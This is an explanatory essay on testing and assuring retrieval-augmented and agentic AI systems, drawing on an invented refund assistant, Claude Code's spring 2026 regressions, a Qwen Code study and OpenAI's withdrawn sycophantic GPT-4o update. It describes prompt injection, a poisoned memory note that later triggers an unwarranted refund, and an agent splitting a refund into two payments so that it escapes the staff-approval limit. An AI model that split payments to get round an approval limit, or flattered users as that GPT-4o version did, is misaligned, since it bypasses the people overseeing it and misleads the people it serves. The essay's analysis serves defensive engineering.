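# Assurance of retrieval-augmented and agentic AI systems: testing prompts, models, data, tools, memory and permissions together

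## What these systems consist of and what ordinary software tests assume

Assurance is justified confidence, based on stated evidence, that a particular system meets a particular claim in a particular use. Engineers have long sought it for aircraft, medical devices and business software. Companies now also need it for systems built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. A *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG) system finds passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model as the basis for its answer. In an *agent*, the model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until it stops. Many products combine retrieval with an agent.

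Besides its program code, such a system's behaviour depends on the instructions developers write for the model in plain language, the model itself, the documents it reads, the services it can call, what it has stored from earlier conversations, and what the surrounding computers allow it to do. Any of these can change while the code stays the same, and two parts that pass their own tests can fail together, so it is often unclear how much assurance a passed test provides.

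An invented example is a refund assistant that an online shop runs in a chat window. It reads the shop's policy documents, looks up orders, keeps notes on customers from one conversation to the next, and can pay out up to 100 dollars per refund without approval. Larger refunds go to a member of staff. The 100-dollar limit follows a worked example in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

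### One question through a RAG pipeline

Suppose a customer writes that the left side of their headphones has stopped working and asks whether it is too late to return them. The headphones arrived 22 days ago.

Long before the question arrived, a program had split the policy documents into chunks of a few paragraphs each, because search works better on short passages and the model can process only a limited amount of text at once. A split can separate a rule from its exception. For example, the policy might let customers return opened electronics within 14 days, and the next paragraph might add that the time limit does not apply to faulty goods. A split between those paragraphs would put the rule and the exception in different chunks.

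An embedding model then turns each chunk into a long list of numbers, which is stored in an index. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a question arrives, the same model converts it into a list too, and the search returns the chunks whose lists are closest, usually by an approximate method that gives up a little accuracy for speed. Many systems add a ranking step, in which a slower model scores a few dozen of these chunks against the question and keeps the best few.

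The software around the model, called its *harness*, then builds the *context*, which is all the text the model receives for one call. Here the context consists of the *system prompt* (standing instructions that the developer places before the user's input), the conversation so far and the chunks that ranked above the cut-off. The model writes its answer from this text. If the chunk with the exception ranked just below the cut-off, the model will answer no. That answer will be wrong even though it is faithful to the passage the model received, and the splitter, the search and the model each worked as designed.

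The standard pipeline cannot recover from this. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a label for survey papers), Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026) describe a fixed order of steps in which the pipeline retrieves once and then generates. The model cannot request the missing paragraph partway through. Retrieving everything doesn't help much either, because models often fail to use relevant text in the middle of a long input.

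### One task through an agent's loop

Suppose the customer now asks for a refund and the assistant works as an agent. The harness sends the model the context, which now includes a list of *tools*, the functions, services or programs that the model can request the harness to run. The model outputs a request, in a set format, to look up the order. The harness runs the lookup, adds the result (80 dollars, delivered 22 days ago) to the context, and calls the model again. The model then requests a search of the policy documents and writes the query itself, perhaps "return period for faulty electronics". This is a better query than the customer's message, and the search finds the exception. Next, the model requests a refund of 80 dollars. The payment service checks the amount against the limit and pays. The harness calls the model one last time to produce a message to the customer, and the loop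 ends.

The sequence of model outputs, tool calls, results and state changes in a run is its *trajectory*, and the stored record of that sequence is a *trace*. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists three points at which the loop can stop: success, refusal and running out of budget.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, put one turn of the loop into a formula:

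aₜ ~ π( · | c(sₜ) )

Here sₜ is everything the system holds at step t, including its stored memory, and c is the harness's procedure for selecting which part of it goes into the context. The model π receives only c(sₜ) and assigns probabilities to possible actions, and the action aₜ is sampled from that distribution. If an engineer shortens the conversation history or reformats the order record, c changes, and the action can change even though the model is the same.

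An *agentic workflow* falls between the fixed pipeline and the free loop, with model calls choosing or carrying out steps within paths that code partly fixes. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recounts Anthropic's advice that developers first try a single model call with retrieval, use a predefined workflow when the subtasks are known, and use an agent when the next step depends on what the last one found. The refund assistant could well be a workflow in which code always looks up the order and searches the policy, and the model only judges whether the policy covers the case. A shop that wanted assurance would have good reason to build it that way, because there would be far fewer paths to test.

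### The configuration

The *configuration* is the exact versions of code, prompts, model, data, tools, memory and permissions in use together at a given time. For the refund assistant it might look like this.

| Part | What it includes | Who can change it | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | The harness, the splitting and indexing programs, the order and refund functions | The shop's engineers | Weekly releases |
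| Prompts | The system prompt, with its rules on tone and on when to call staff | Engineers, product managers, support leads | Any day, sometimes outside a release |
| Model | The language model and its settings, the embedding and ranking models | The provider; engineers who choose a version | Every few months, or without notice if nobody fixed the version |
| Data | Policy documents and their index | Legal and support staff; a nightly indexing job | Several times a month |
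| Tools | Order database, payment service, email | Other teams and outside companies | On their own schedules |
| Memory | Notes on customers | The assistant, out of what customers write | Every conversation |
| Permissions | The refund limit, passwords and keys, which databases it can read | Finance and security staff | Rarely |

In many companies, only the item in the first row reliably goes through code review and an automated test suite. Memory is the most unusual of the seven because people outside the company help write it.

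The last row needs a distinction between *permissions*, which are what the surrounding systems technically allow an agent to do, and *authorization*, which is what the user or organisation has asked or allowed it to do. Authorization may be narrower. For example, the assistant's permissions let it refund 90 dollars to someone the shop owes nothing, but its authorization doesn't cover that refund.

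This list omits the computing resources available to the agent, which can also affect test results. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment in which engineers ran one set of programming tasks with the same Claude model and the same harness, varying only the machines' computing resources. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no resource limit than under the strictest one. Part of the gain came from fewer crashes, and the rest came from solutions that a small machine could not run, such as those that begin by installing large software packages. A refund assistant needs less memory, but a shorter time-out on the order database could plausibly affect its success rate in a similar way.

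### What "the model passed" leaves open

People tend to confuse the terms testing, evaluation and monitoring. *Testing* runs all or part of a system on chosen inputs and compares the results with what should happen. *Evaluation* gives an AI system a set of tasks and scores the results, so it typically produces a rate rather than a pass or a fail. Scoring for agents should be based on the state of the world as well as the agent's words. In Anthropic's example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) defines *monitoring* as any measurement of a system once it is at least partly in operation.

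NIST, the US standards institute, defines *assurance* as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved", and adds that the confidence is relative to specific claims and comes from methods that generate credible evidence. Testing, evaluation and monitoring supply the evidence, but someone still has to state the claim and argue that the evidence supports it. "The refund assistant is safe" is too vague to support. The claim has to be specific enough that one can ask what would show it to be true, such as "No customer receives more than 100 dollars for one order without approval from staff".

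If the shop's supplier reports that the new model passed its evaluations, that result describes the model inside a particular harness, on particular tasks. Zhang and colleagues collected cases in which the harness made a large difference. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of tasks in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own. The six leading models, all in the standard harness, differed by only 4.9 points. This is a position paper that gathers results favourable to its thesis, and the choice of model also matters. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) cites a rise from 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 73.2% with Opus 4 inside a single harness. A much better model will score higher in almost any harness, but the harness can change how models of similar strength rank.

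A more careful measurement comes from Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, who analysed results from 22 agent benchmarks and asked how far a ranking would hold up under new conditions. Their coefficient for ranking models runs from 0 to 1 and has this form:

R = M / ( M + MT/t + MH/h + E/(t·h) )

M is the variance in scores due to lasting differences between models. MT is the variance that arises because particular models suit particular tasks, MH is the variance that arises because particular models suit particular harnesses, and E is the remaining variance; t and h are the numbers of tasks and harnesses in the evaluation. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for rankings of fixed pairs of model and harness, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for rankings of models apart from any harness. Running more tasks does little to make the model-only rankings more reliable,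 because a larger t shrinks two of the terms in the formula but leaves MH/h unchanged. Where limited harness coverage was the main source of uncertainty, even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised reliability by at most 0.097.

Safety results also depend on the harness and system prompt. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites preliminary experiments at OpenAI on how readily an agent would compromise computer systems outside its task. The measured tendency could be more than a hundred times lower under the production harness and system prompt than in the research set-up. This figure comes from the developer and from a single evaluation, so it should not be applied to other risks. But it does mean that testing a model in the wrong harness can raise a false alarm as well as miss a danger.

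Testing the right pair of model and harness does not settle whether the configuration is acceptable for this use. Hardy and colleagues point out that doing well on further tasks like those in a benchmark does not show that the benchmark represents real use. A system that handles 95% of simulated complaints correctly may be excellent by leaderboard standards, but whether the shop can accept the other 5% depends on what happens in them. Refunding a thief who gave someone else's order number is far more serious than making a clumsy apology, and no score for the model shows which kind of failure occurred.

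### Five mismatches

In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) reviewed 262 papers on validating agents and named five points where the assumptions of classical software testing do not fit agents. They acknowledge that their picture of classical testing is simplified. It describes component testing, but careful engineers always did more than that.

**Determinacy.** A classical test expects the same input to give the same result, or one that differs in a predictable way. If the refund assistant receives the headphone complaint ten times, it may look up the order first in six runs, search the policy first in three, and ask for a photograph in one. All ten runs could be fine. A test that requires one exact sequence will fail good runs, but a looser test may pass bad ones. Testers therefore have to define which variation is acceptable, which requires running each case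 several times. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) shows how misleading a single run can be. On 15 simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, changing the harness lowered GPT-4o's average score from 0.667 to 0.400. When a run with Claude Sonnet 4.6 was repeated with nothing changed, the score rose from 0.733 to 0.867, a chance difference half as large as the one from changing the harness.

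Classical software practice builds confidence in a whole system by testing its parts and a limited number of the connections between them. Suppose a customer returns a jacket that cost 150 dollars. The refund tool rejects any amount above 100 dollars, and its tests confirm this. The system prompt tells the model to settle valid complaints without delay, and tests on small orders confirm that it does. Together, the tool and the prompt allow the model to request 100 dollars and then 50. Each payment is within the limit, so the full refund goes through without the staff approval that the limit was meant to require. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, looked for such combinations in 157 open-source agent projects. In 78.3% of the projects, they found that an action the software checks in one mode, such as an interactive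 session, might be reachable through another, such as an automatic mode or a setup script. These are candidates for review, not confirmed faults, but testing one route does not show how the other behaves.

**Specification.** A test requires a definition of correct behaviour. "Refuse refunds above 100 dollars" is easy to test, but two experienced support workers might disagree about half the examples under a rule such as "Pass difficult cases to staff when appropriate". Anthropic's guide combines two methods for its own refund case. Code checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than 100 dollars, sent a confirmation and finished within ten turns. A second language model uses written criteria to grade whether the agent showed empathy and explained the outcome clearly. This works for much of the job, but the written criteria can also be wrong. The same guide describes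 a flight-booking task that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" because it found a loophole in the airline's policy, and calls the result a better solution for the user. That may be right, but an airline, or a shop with a refund policy, might take the opposite view, and the specification should have settled that disagreement.

**Environment.** Testers usually replace live services with stand-ins that respond quickly with clean data. The refund assistant's stand-in order database has a delivery date for every parcel, but the real one has blanks where couriers failed to report, and the model has to interpret them. Real customers also paste in half an email thread, change their minds, or lie. Rao and colleagues point out that evaluation before release happens mostly in controlled settings, which leave out the dynamics of real use. Mirto and colleagues conclude that agents need simulation, deliberately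 hostile scenarios and monitoring in the environment where they operate.

**Time.** In March a customer tells the assistant that a shop employee once promised free returns for life, and the assistant stores this as a fact about the customer. In June, in another conversation, the note enters the context and the assistant pays for a return it should have declined. Nobody released anything in between, and the test suite still passes because it starts every case with an empty memory. Mirto and colleagues would say the evidence has decayed, because a claim that was sound at release has gone stale without any release test failing. Only 14 of their 262 papers deal mainly with this dimension. NIST adapted its definition of assurance from an international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering*, whose 2019 edition does not cover operational, continuously managed services such as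 the refund assistant.

### The objection that none of this is new

All this may be familiar to an experienced engineer, because conventional software has always depended on configuration files, data and services that other people run. For example, if a payment service issues a refund but its reply is lost, the caller may try again and the customer will receive the money twice. Payment engineers have dealt with this fault for decades. They give each request an identifier so that the service recognises the repeat and ignores it. This works just as well when a language model makes the second attempt.

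Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google described the wider problem in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) as "Changing Anything Changes Everything", or CACE. A machine-learning model mixes its inputs, so a change in one can alter the weight of all the others. Changes to settings, sampling methods or the choice of data can have similarly wide effects. Sculley and colleagues warned that even correcting an input can do harm. If another team repairs a badly calibrated signal without notice, a model that had adapted to the error may suddenly behave differently. Similarly, when several models vote on an answer, improving one can make the combined answer worse if its remaining mistakes now coincide with those of the others. They also observed that engineers treated configuration as an afterthought, although it could run to more lines than the code. They considered tests of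 components and whole systems valuable, but wrote that these cannot show that a system works as intended while the world around it changes. They therefore recommended live monitoring with automatic responses.

These problems predate machine learning. Sculley and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete code paths behaved unexpectedly. Monitoring also has a long history. According to Rao and colleagues, software developers were already settling on practices that build in automated checks throughout a program's life by 2008.

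Mirto and colleagues rightly concede much of the objection. They write that engineers of physical control systems already face largely the same environment mismatch, and people who test concurrent and distributed software have long coped with results that vary from run to run. They claim that three properties create new problems or at least worsen old ones: an agent's possible actions are too open-ended to list, its interfaces are partly in natural language, and its memory changes how it behaves later.

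The first of these seems the most important. Sculley and colleagues were writing about systems like spam filters and advertising auctions, in which a model produces a score and ordinary code uses it to choose among a few actions that a programmer specified in advance. If its inputs are corrupted, a spam filter will misfile mail, perhaps a lot of it, but it will not email the customer list to a stranger, because no code connects the score to that action. In the refund assistant, the model's interpretation of a text determines which tools run, in what order, and with what amounts. A tester can list the tools, but not the sequences in which a model might use them or what might lead it to do so.

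The second property undermines the automatic interface tests that engineers rely on. Suppose the payment company changes the description of its refund tool from "amount to refund" to "amount to refund, including shipping". The function takes the same input as before, so every interface test passes, but the model reads the new description and starts adding shipping costs. The description has acted as part of the program. A sentence in a document or a customer's message can do the same, and when the text comes from an untrusted source and the model treats it as an instruction, this is called *prompt injection*. Older learning systems also changed with their data, but usually through scheduled retraining, whereas the notes in the refund assistant's memory change while it is in use.

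### What carries over

Classical methods are still useful, but each has a narrower scope. Mirto and colleagues list unit tests for components that reliably give the same output for the same input, contract tests where one service calls another, hazard analysis of particular tools and handovers, fault injection (deliberately feeding the system errors), and version control for models and tool definitions. In the refund assistant, a unit test can show that the payment function rejects $100.01, whatever a customer persuades the model to request. Fault injection can make the order database return a blank date so that testers can record what the assistant does next. Hazard analysis of the refund tool should reveal the jacket problem when analysts consider what happens if the tool is called twice for one order. A few lines of code that count refunds per order rather than per call would fix it. Sculley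 and colleagues' advice to limit a system's actions and alert a person when it reaches a limit still applies unchanged.

These are reasons to move rules from the prompt into code wherever they are precise enough. But code cannot decide whether the headphones were faulty or whether the assistant should have believed the customer. That part of the behaviour needs tests of whole trajectories, which developers have been slower to write. Of the 157 projects that Dai and colleagues examined, 87.3% had conventional tests and 60.5% had tests aimed at security or safety, but only 49.7% had some form of evaluation of the agent's behaviour, and only eight (5.1%) had tests for prompt injection or similar attacks. These figures don't measure how good the tests are.

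Whole-system tests cannot replace the smaller ones either. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Mullen and Gunderman (2026) describe developers of coding agents who run a large benchmark, see the overall score shift by a few points, and have no idea why. They recommend behavioural evaluations, each of which checks whether one expected behaviour occurs. For the refund assistant, one might check only that it looks up the order before promising any money.

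The cause of a known fault can be hard to find. Ge and colleagues retell the case of Claude Research, an Anthropic product in which a lead agent sends several others to search in parallel. Users complained that it missed information that was easy to find. The team could not tell whether the agents were writing poor queries, choosing poor sources or running into broken tools, because each problem would have produced the same disappointing answer. They located the failures only after adding tracing to the live system.

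## Prompts and settings: the Claude Code regressions of March and April 2026

Anthropic met the same difficulty on a larger scale in spring 2026, with its programming agent Claude Code. From early March, users complained that the agent had become forgetful, repetitive and less intelligent. Engineers quickly ruled out a fault in serving the model, but took until late April to explain the complaints. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which Anthropic published on 23 April, attributes the complaints to three changes to the software and instructions around the model. The changes also reached two related products, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork.

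| Change | Purpose | In effect | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, from high to medium | Shorter waits | 4 March to 7 April, longer for some subscribers | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Clearing of old reasoning after an idle hour, which then recurred on every turn | Cheaper, faster return to old sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limit in the system prompt | Less wordy output | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

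Only the clearing of old reasoning involved a coding mistake. The effort setting and the length limit worked as the engineers intended, but the product still got worse.

### A fault that needed an idle hour

According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so Claude Code sends the full context again on every turn. That context normally includes the reasoning the model wrote before its earlier actions. To avoid reprocessing all this text, the provider caches its work on each request and reuses it for the next one, up to the first point where the text differs. It has to recompute everything after that point, so a change near the start means redoing most of the work.

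Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team wrote on the forum Hacker News that when a developer returns to a session after more than an hour, the cache has expired and the provider has to process the whole conversation again. In an extreme case that could be 900,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text), enough to use up a significant part of a subscriber's allowance with one message. He said the team had tried advising users on social media and adding a tip in the product to start a new conversation. It then tried removing parts of the old context, and removing the reasoning worked best.

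The plan was reasonable. The cache was already useless on the first request after an idle hour, so Claude Code would tell the server to drop all the old reasoning except the latest block, making that request shorter and cheaper. Claude Code would send the full history again from the next turn.

Once a session had passed the one-hour mark, every later request from that process carried the same instruction. Suppose Claude Code is speeding up a shop's website. It considers storing prices for an hour, rejects the idea because prices change every few minutes, and makes the price lookup faster instead. Then the developer goes to lunch. For the rest of the afternoon, the model's context contains the new lookup but not the reason for rejecting stored prices, so it may well propose storing them. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, a new turn began and the reasoning behind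 that tool call was lost too.

The fault also defeated the purpose of the change that introduced it, because each clearing altered the text of the next request so that it no longer matched the cache. Anthropic believes this is why some users reported reaching their usage limits faster than expected.

The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests (which run the whole product as a user would), automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff. The company does not describe those tests in detail, but they could have missed the fault. A test that finishes in a few minutes never reaches the one-hour mark, and one that simulates an idle hour but checks only the next request will find the behaviour the engineers wanted. To catch the fault, a test has to simulate the idle hour and then continue the conversation beyond the next request.

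The fault was also hard to find because it arose from the interaction between Claude Code's handling of context, the API (the interface through which software calls the model) and the reasoning feature. According to Anthropic's *Context editing*, the server clears content just before the text reaches the model, while the program on the user's machine keeps the full history. An engineer who inspected that local history would have found nothing cleared. Two unrelated experiments further hid the fault. One affected how an internal version queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions, even in the builds that customers used. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

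Idle sessions, which Anthropic called a "corner case", were routine for some users. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in his blog post *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 such sessions open on his machine and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones. 6keZbCECT2uB also often left sessions for hours or days. These two heavy users may not be representative, but Anthropic had built the feature because people returned to old sessions often enough for the cost to matter, which was also a reason to test what happened after they returned.

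A conventional test would have caught this fault. It could set the program's clock forward by 61 minutes, send three messages, and check that only the first request included the instruction to clear old reasoning. Such a test gives the same result every time and doesn't need to run a language model. The experienced engineer in the previous section would recognise this kind of fault at once, although its symptoms looked like a decline in the model.

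### Two changes that worked as written

Effort is a setting that guides how much the model reasons before it acts. According to *Adaptive thinking*, a guide from AWS, the Amazon cloud business that sells access to Claude, models of this generation always reason first at high effort. At medium effort, they reason moderately and may skip reasoning for very simple queries.

Anthropic launched Opus 4.6 in Claude Code at high effort in February. Some users found that the model occasionally reasoned for so long that the screen appeared frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results with much shorter waits on most tasks, so the company made medium the default and explained why in an in-product message. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see and change, but most people stayed on medium. On 7 April,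 Anthropic reversed the decision after more customers said they would rather start with the more intelligent setting and turn it down for simple work.

The tests measured the drop in quality, but engineers misjudged how much users would mind. "Slightly" lower quality across most tasks may also hide a larger loss on the few hard ones, which are probably the tasks people remember. Anthropic has not published the breakdown. More runs of the same evaluation would have measured the drop more precisely but would not have made the decision easier. Anthropic had not stated a limit on how much quality it would give up for speed, and it needed one, preferably based on what users chose when they tried both.

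Whether medium effort is a good setting depends on the model. In Claude Code, Opus 4.7 started at "xhigh", a level above high, and Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* advised users who were upgrading to experiment with effort rather than keep their old setting. The API default for the later Opus 5.5 is medium again, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. A setting that passed testing with one model needs to be tested again with the next.

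Engineers added the length limit while adjusting Claude Code for Opus 4.7, which wrote more than its predecessor. They began these adjustments a few weeks before launch. The limit was a line in the system prompt instructing the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to keep final responses within 100 words unless the task needed more detail. It passed several weeks of internal testing, and none of the evaluations they ran showed a regression. They released it with Opus 4.7 on 16 April.

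Anthropic had observed that the model's wordiness made it smarter on hard problems. If so, a word limit between tool calls restricts some of the text the model uses to work out what to do next. An evaluation of mostly easier tasks could miss that harm. This could plausibly explain why the line passed testing, but Anthropic has not said which evaluations it ran before the release.

Engineers found the harm by *ablation*, which means removing one part of a system to measure what it contributes. They ran a broader set of evaluations than before, with and without individual lines of the system prompt. One evaluation showed a 3% drop with the length limit in place, for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. They removed that line in the 20 April release.

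The 3% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic does not state whether it means three percentage points or 3% of the earlier score, or how many times it ran the evaluation, and it takes many runs to distinguish such a small drop from chance. Anyone who tests many lines on many evaluations will also see some drops by chance. The same drop appeared in two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Removing the line was still sensible, because doing so had little downside and the complaints were real.

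Ablating one line at a time can also miss harmful lines. Anthropic reports that the length limit did its damage in combination with other changes to the prompt. Removing one line can reveal a harmful combination because it breaks the combination. But if two lines each make the model too brief, removing either one leaves the other in effect, and both may look harmless. A prompt with 40 instructions needs 40 tests for single lines and 780 for every pair, so engineers have to guess which pairs matter.

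There is some reason to suspect such a pair here. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes* (2026) reports that a Reddit user found instructions to be brief still in the prompt after the announced removal. The user quoted the words "short and concise", which are not from the length limit, so they may belong to a separate line that Anthropic never promised to remove. InfoQ takes the user's successful workaround as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis. That seems too generous, because the workaround also countered several other instructions.

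Customers can now run a simple form of ablation themselves. In September 2026, Claude Code gained a command that runs a set of test cases with and without a plugin (an add-on package) and compares the scores, according to Anthropic's *What's new* (2026).

### Why the complaints looked like chance

Each change affected different people at different times. On 1 April, a developer who kept the default effort and returned to old sessions would have had two of the problems. A colleague who had chosen high effort and started a new session for each task would have had neither, so each might have doubted the other's account. On 17 April, the length limit affected both.

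An average hides this kind of fault. Suppose developers resume one session in ten after an idle hour, and the clearing fault lowers the success rate in those sessions from 70% to 50%. The overall rate falls only from 70% to 68%, which could easily be mistaken for normal weekly variation. Grouping the sessions by idle time would show the 20-point drop. Anthropic's engineers started investigating in early March, but they could not at first distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback, and neither their own use nor their evaluations reproduced the problems.

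The dates in the report don't hold for every customer. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists a return to high effort in its notes for 7 April, but only for Team and Enterprise customers and those who pay through the API or a cloud provider. Anthropic announced the same change for Pro and Max subscribers, on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, in its summary for the week of 20 April, so their lower default apparently lasted about two weeks longer than the report suggests.

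The release notes for the relevant versions mention the effort change, but not the clearing of old reasoning, its repair or the new length limit, even though they include a fix for extra blank lines in a display. Developers who build on such a product need to know when its system prompt changes, just as they need to know when a library changes.

Anthropic's report convincingly shows that the three changes did harm, but they may not account for every complaint. Stella Laurenzo had published an analysis of 6,852 session files from work on a compiler, which showed Claude Code reading less before it edited. InfoQ considers her findings a close match for Anthropic's three causes. But according to Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), a personal blog, the number of files read per edit in her logs began falling from 6.6 to 2.0 in mid-February, before the first of the three changes.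 Cherny, who posts on Hacker News as bcherny, pointed to an earlier change, made on 9 February, that let Opus 4.6 determine how long to reason on each turn. In another exchange, he read five transcripts from a dissatisfied user and found that every request had used high effort, yet the model had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number.

### What Anthropic promised

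Anthropic credits the diagnosis to users who sent feedback from inside the product and users who posted specific, reproducible examples online. Its promises are meant to make it less dependent on such reports in future.

| Promised change | Fault it addresses | Would it have caught the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| More staff use the exact public build | Clearing of old reasoning | Perhaps. The display change hid the fault in most command-line sessions of that build too. |
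| Automated code review sees related code repositories | Clearing of old reasoning | Probably, with a strong enough model |
| A broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt | Length limit | Yes, if it includes the evaluation that later showed the drop |
| Continued ablation, and tools for reviewing prompt changes | Length limit | Ablation did find it. The tools show reviewers the line but not its effect. |
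| Guidance to apply model-specific changes only to the intended model | Length limit | In part. It would have spared Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. |
| Trial periods, broader evaluations and gradual release for changes that may reduce intelligence | Effort default, and possibly the other two | Probably sooner than 7 April |

The entry on code review is based on a retrospective test in which Anthropic gave its review tool the faulty change and the other repositories needed to understand it. The tool found the fault with Opus 4.7 but not with Opus 4.6. This supports the idea that reviewers had been looking at too little of the system. But the test covered only one known fault, and Anthropic does not report how often the tool raises false alarms on sound changes, which matters because a tool that objected to every change would also have found this fault.

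The guidance on model-specific changes has a different weakness because it is itself a prompt. Anthropic put it in a CLAUDE.md file, which contains standing instructions for Claude Code when it works on a project. A check in the code that keeps a prompt line written for Opus 4.7 from reaching any other model would be more reliable.

Gradual release is probably the most useful item for the effort default, because if half of users had moved to medium effort in March, engineers could have compared the two groups' complaints from the same week. But running several gradual releases at once also gives users different experiences, which is what made these regressions so confusing. The method works only if each piece of feedback includes the configuration that produced it.

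The list does not include the clock test for resumed sessions. Engineers may well have added one with the repair, as is normal practice. This test takes the least effort of the checks discussed here and is the most certain to catch the clearing fault.

### Thirty-five releases of another agent

*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, July 2026) offers a broader comparison than one company's account of a single spring, which could be unusual. The researchers kept the model fixed and changed only the harness of Qwen Code, an open-source programming agent from Alibaba. They tested 35 releases, from v0.0.10 to v0.10.3, with Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct running on their own server so that no provider could change the model without their knowledge. Each release attempted the same 50 tasks twice, for 3,500 runs in total. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection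 of real faults in open-source software whose repairs can be tested automatically. The researchers measured the share of tasks solved, the tokens used per task and the number of tool calls.

The share of tasks solved ranged from 23% to 39% across the 35 releases, with no significant trend. One of the earliest releases, v0.0.14, had the highest share. Ben Sghaier and colleagues attribute the swings to the harness, but chance could explain a good part of them. Two runs of the same task with the same release had different outcomes 12.3% of the time, and that alone would produce a range of about ten percentage points across 35 identical releases.

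The rise in token use is much clearer. The first nine releases used about 391,000 tokens per task on average and the latest about 668,000, an increase of over 70%. The opening text of each task, which includes the system prompt and tool descriptions, grew by about 8%, and the agent took 18% more turns. Because the harness sends the whole conversation again on each turn, these increases compound.

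Some of the growth was sudden. Between v0.1.4 and v0.1.5, released a day apart, tokens per task rose by 52%, from 216,600 to 329,900, while the share of tasks solved stayed at 26%. Developers had rewritten the agent's search tools and changed how it presented tool results to the model. Between v0.2.3 and v0.3.0, tokens rose by 131%, but success also rose, from 26% to 33%, so the extra tokens may have helped. Elsewhere, the paper gives the increases for these two releases as 139% and 182%, but the token counts support the lower figures.

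All of these changes passed the project's automated checks. Qwen Code had more than 300 unit, integration and end-to-end tests, but none of the public ones ran the agent on representative programming tasks or set a limit on tokens or tool calls. A test can confirm that the new search tool finds the right lines in a file without revealing that the new format of its results makes the model search three times instead of once. Ben Sghaier and colleagues suspect that developers left out such evaluations because of their cost. The project averaged ten releases a week, counting previews, while the experiment took several weeks of computing.

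They also conclude that changes to context management, the part of the harness where Claude Code's clearing fault arose, are especially risky, but the statistical evidence for this is weak. Their main analysis of components compared ten parts of the harness on nine characteristics and three measures, giving up to 270 combinations. Five were statistically significant, fewer than the 13 or so that chance alone would produce at the usual 5% threshold. The paper describes a correction for multiple comparisons, but the p-values it prints for these results match uncorrected ones.

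The Claude Code case looks typical in that changes to a harness can pass every conventional test and still alter how well an agent works or how much it costs to run. But Anthropic evaluated its agent before release and still missed the effect of the length limit, whereas Qwen Code's public tests did not evaluate the agent at all. The harm in Qwen Code was also mainly higher cost. The researchers acknowledge that their Qwen Code results cover only one harness, with one model, on one kind of task.

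They recommend that developers measure task success and token use across releases. Doing so would have flagged the jump in v0.1.5 and, with enough hard tasks, might have caught Anthropic's length limit. It would not have caught the clearing fault, because each task in their experiment began in a new session and had to finish within ten minutes.

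## Models: a withdrawn GPT-4o update and three faults in serving Claude

Ben Sghaier and colleagues could keep their model fixed because they ran it on their own server. Most companies pay a provider to run one, and what they call "the model" is then a set of weights and a serving system, which can change separately. The *weights* are the numbers, often billions of them, that training produces and that determine the probability of each possible next token. The *serving system*, which runs the weights, includes the servers and their chips, the software that routes requests to them, and the code that picks a token from the probabilities. In April 2025 OpenAI released new weights for GPT-4o that made ChatGPT worse. A few months later, faults in Anthropic's serving system made several Claude models worse, although their weights hadn't changed.

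### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI rolled out the GPT-4o update on 24 and 25 April. The new version was sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree with users and please them. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, staff had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. They changed the system prompt late that night to limit the harm, and on Monday they began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

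OpenAI gives a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, among other things. The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

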